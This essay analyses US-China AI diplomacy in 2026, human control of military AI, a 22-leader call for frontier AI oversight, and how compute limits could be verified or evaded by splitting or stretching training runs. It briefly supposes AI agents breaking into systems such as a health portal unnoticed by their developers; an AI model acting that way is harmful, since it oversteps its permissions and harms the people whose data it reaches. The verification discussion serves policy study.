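During Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed to formalize the dialogue and include an "incident line". Bessent said he wanted the two sides to agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

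The White House announced the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the incident channel after Xi's state visit later that week. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the administration didn't define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that the kind of notice each side would give the other is also unclear.

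In 2026, developers took days or months to notice what their own agents had done. This makes the channel different from the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, to which some people have compared it, because a government knows when it has launched a missile. If an American agent had broken into a Chinese health portal and the intrusion had come to light as slowly as the Medicare breach did, American officials might have had nothing to report for almost three months. If China had found the agent first, it might have taken the intrusion for a deliberate attack.

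American and Chinese trade negotiators now coordinate most of the work on AI, according to Fudan University, which cites Reuters. Their contacts are frequent and fairly stable, but the same officials are also bargaining over tariffs and chips, and could hold up a safety measure to gain something else.

On 10 November, Bessent said in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He still described the alert channel as something they had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Most of the 2026 breaches happened during tests of this kind, so an exchange would be more useful if it covered how to contain tests as well as what to test for.

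Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA reports that neither government put this in a written statement. They could have done so, since at the same summit the two leaders and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

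Without a text, the agreement's content depends on who describes it. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions". In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he says both sides agreed that no major operation should start without a person involved. If an officer orders an attack and drones then choose their own targets, the attack satisfies the rule about starting an operation but breaks the one about any military decision. In Xinhua's version, which appears in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to remain under human control. That version does not mention how either army makes decisions.

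Even a precise rule would be hard for outsiders to verify. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds still counts as human involvement.

None of these agreements slows AI development. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed any "globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. The same week, however, he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has warned that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. Bessent has said that AI companies can slow down whenever they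 want, which leaves each company with the problem of slowing down alone.

China hasn't offered a slowdown either. When its Foreign Ministry announced the talks in May, it spoke of promoting AI development as well as improving governance. Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States has more room for caution than Trump's statements suggest, and a faster American push might prompt China to start racing.

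### The call by 22 leaders

Other governments have asked for more. On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint call for control of frontier AI models. The 22 leaders who endorsed it include the president of the European Commission and the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, Spain and South Africa, according to Hindustan Times (2026).

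They want developers to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents. Most ambitiously, they ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI passes certain capability thresholds. The call is not binding and leaves those thresholds to later negotiations.

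The United States, China, Britain and France, which hold four of the five permanent seats on the UN Security Council, did not sign. Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese. The other members could set up an institution without them, but its inspectors couldn't enter an American or Chinese data centre without permission.

The signatories can still act at home. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, whose leaders also endorsed the call, both host data centres that use American chips. The two governments could require the owners to register every advanced chip and report who rents it, which would help close a gap that the United States has struggled to close with export controls.

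### How each side could check an agreement

If the two governments agreed that neither country would train a model above a certain size without telling the other, they would not have to take each other's word for it, because training a large model takes a lot of equipment that the other side could look for.

California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A modern AI chip might manage about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and a training run might last 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The number of chips needed is

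10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000.

With cooling and networking, each chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the run needs about 40 megawatts, enough for more than 30,000 American homes. A country would struggle to hide such a site's power lines and cooling equipment from satellites.

However, plenty of ordinary data centres use 40 megawatts. Satellite pictures and electricity records can show inspectors where to look, but someone still has to find out what the chips are doing. Five kinds of evidence could support one another:

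- **Chip records.** Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could start from the factories' production figures and follow each chip to its owner.
- **Location checks.** A chip can send a signed reply to a nearby server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is less than 150 kilometres away.
- **Inspections.** Inspectors can visit a site and compare the chips in the racks with the register.
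- **Workload checks.** Chips that train one large model together exchange data constantly, while chips that answer customers' questions need much less contact with one another. Inspectors could measure or limit that traffic without reading it.
- **Whistleblowers.** Engineers who work on a secret project know about it before any satellite does.

Inspectors could check a declared training run more thoroughly by repeating part of it. The developer would save copies of the model during training and give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each one. The inspectors would later pick two successive copies at random, repeat the training between them and check whether the result matched the later copy. The developer would probably insist on doing this in a building that neither government controlled, because whoever repeats the training has access to the model.

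Random checks can reveal missing chips from a small sample. If a country had registered 880,000 chips and secretly moved 29,000 of them (3.3 percent) to a hidden site, an inspector who asked to see 100 registered chips at random would have a better than 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.967¹⁰⁰). One missing chip could be a clerical error, so the inspector would then have to check more. Random checks can't detect chips that were never registered.

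Whistleblowers could help with those, but the two countries are not equally open. An American engineer can go to a newspaper or, in some cases, rely on laws such as SB 53. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret project to foreigners would risk prison. An agreement could promise to protect people who report violations, though each government might regard its own whistleblowers as spies.

### Why a limit on computing power weakens over time

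The threshold of 29,000 chips is based on today's algorithms. DeepSeek V4 Pro apparently needed only about a seventh of the computing power that GPT-5 had used eight months earlier. With the same saving, a run that now takes 10²⁶ operations would need about 4,100 chips and less than 6 megawatts, which would be much easier to hide. An agreement would have to lower its limit regularly, and each time it would cover more data centres that do harmless work.

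A cheat could also spread the work across sites or over a longer period. Ten sites would need about 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts each, though slower connections between them would reduce efficiency. A single site could use about 9,600 chips if the run took 300 days instead of 100. Inspectors therefore gain most by watching the total number of chips in a country, because splitting a run among sites doesn't reduce that total.

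Improvements after the main training run are even harder to verify. MIRI points out that further training and better software around a model can make it considerably more capable in ways that even its developers don't foresee. An intelligence recursion might consist of thousands of copies of an existing model writing code and testing ideas, with no unusually large training run, which would look much like a busy company using AI. A limit on training wouldn't cover this, so inspectors would need to check workloads on chips that run models as well as chips that train them.

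Hendrycks and Khoja list location checks and AI-assisted inspections among the measures states could pursue, and think recent work on them is promising but early. AI Frontiers objects that such tools might not be ready before AI passes the thresholds that matter. Governments can take simpler steps first, starting with a reliable list of who has the chips.

### How poorly governments track chips now

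The United States has tried for years to keep its best chips away from Chinese developers, and its own records show how hard the chips are to track. American officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, of smuggling chips to China, though nobody has yet proved it. According to a *New York Times* investigation that Lau and colleagues summarise, Commerce Department agents investigated for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted the department and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure.

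The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, about a year after the case changed hands. Government officials disagreed about the delay, and Mint reports that Bessent had blamed the Commerce Department for leaving Megaspeed off the list.

If American investigators can't quickly establish where one American company's chips have gone, an international inspector would struggle to track the chips of two countries. A country that wanted to cheat could train the model in the earlier example with only 29,000 chips.

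Licence records are another poor substitute for counting chips. On 19 November, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. Tencent had approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. If all the chips performed like the one in the example, 880,000 would be enough for about 30 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

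But none of those chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending its H200 chips to China. Bessent has spoken of a "paucity" of Chinese orders. Someone who counted licences would therefore overestimate China's computing power, and someone who looked only at official shipments would miss any smuggled chips. The same records can lead to both errors that AI Frontiers warns about, a false alarm and a missed threat.

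A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Until the Commerce Department restricted the practice on 16 November, Chinese developers could legally rent restricted chips in data centres outside China. Location checks would not have detected this, because the chips were where they were supposed to be. Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. This helps against smuggling, but dealing with renting would also require customer records.

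American records will also cover a smaller share of China's chips if China makes more of its own. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind. Verification would still need access to Chinese factories. Export controls can't provide that access and may make China less willing to allow it.

### Biological weapons and nuclear material

Countries have tried arms control with almost no verification. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

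The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention, then broke it on an enormous scale and hid much of the work inside an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Until Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme's existence in 1992, the best verification anyone had was the account of Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989.

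Negotiators later drafted a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets and defensive research. AI companies could make the same objection to inspectors in their data centres, with some justification.

Nuclear safeguards work better because inspectors can measure nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for a bomb. Its inspectors weigh material, seal containers and install cameras to check whether any material is missing. This system also failed in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme before 1991 while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. Many countries have since accepted a stronger agreement that lets the agency ask to visit other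 sites.

North Korea shows a different weakness, because inspectors did their job but other governments didn't find a response that worked. In 1992, the inspectors found inconsistencies in the country's account of its plutonium. North Korea eventually expelled them, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Advanced chips resemble uranium in that they are physical objects that few factories can produce. But unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, the computing power needed for a given AI capability can fall sevenfold in eight months. A finished model is more like a germ, because anyone who obtains one copy can make more. Inspectors might catch a state training a forbidden model, but they would have little chance of finding every copy of an existing one.

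The IAEA's full safeguards apply to countries that have given up nuclear weapons. The United States and China, which have nuclear weapons, accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agreement would require them to open their most valuable AI projects to each other. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1987, when they agreed to ban a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch the missiles being destroyed and monitor factory gates. Those inspectors had an easier task, because a single forbidden missile was proof of a violation. Under an AI agreement, both countries would keep millions of chips, and inspectors would have to work out whether anyone was using a few thousand of them for a prohibited purpose.
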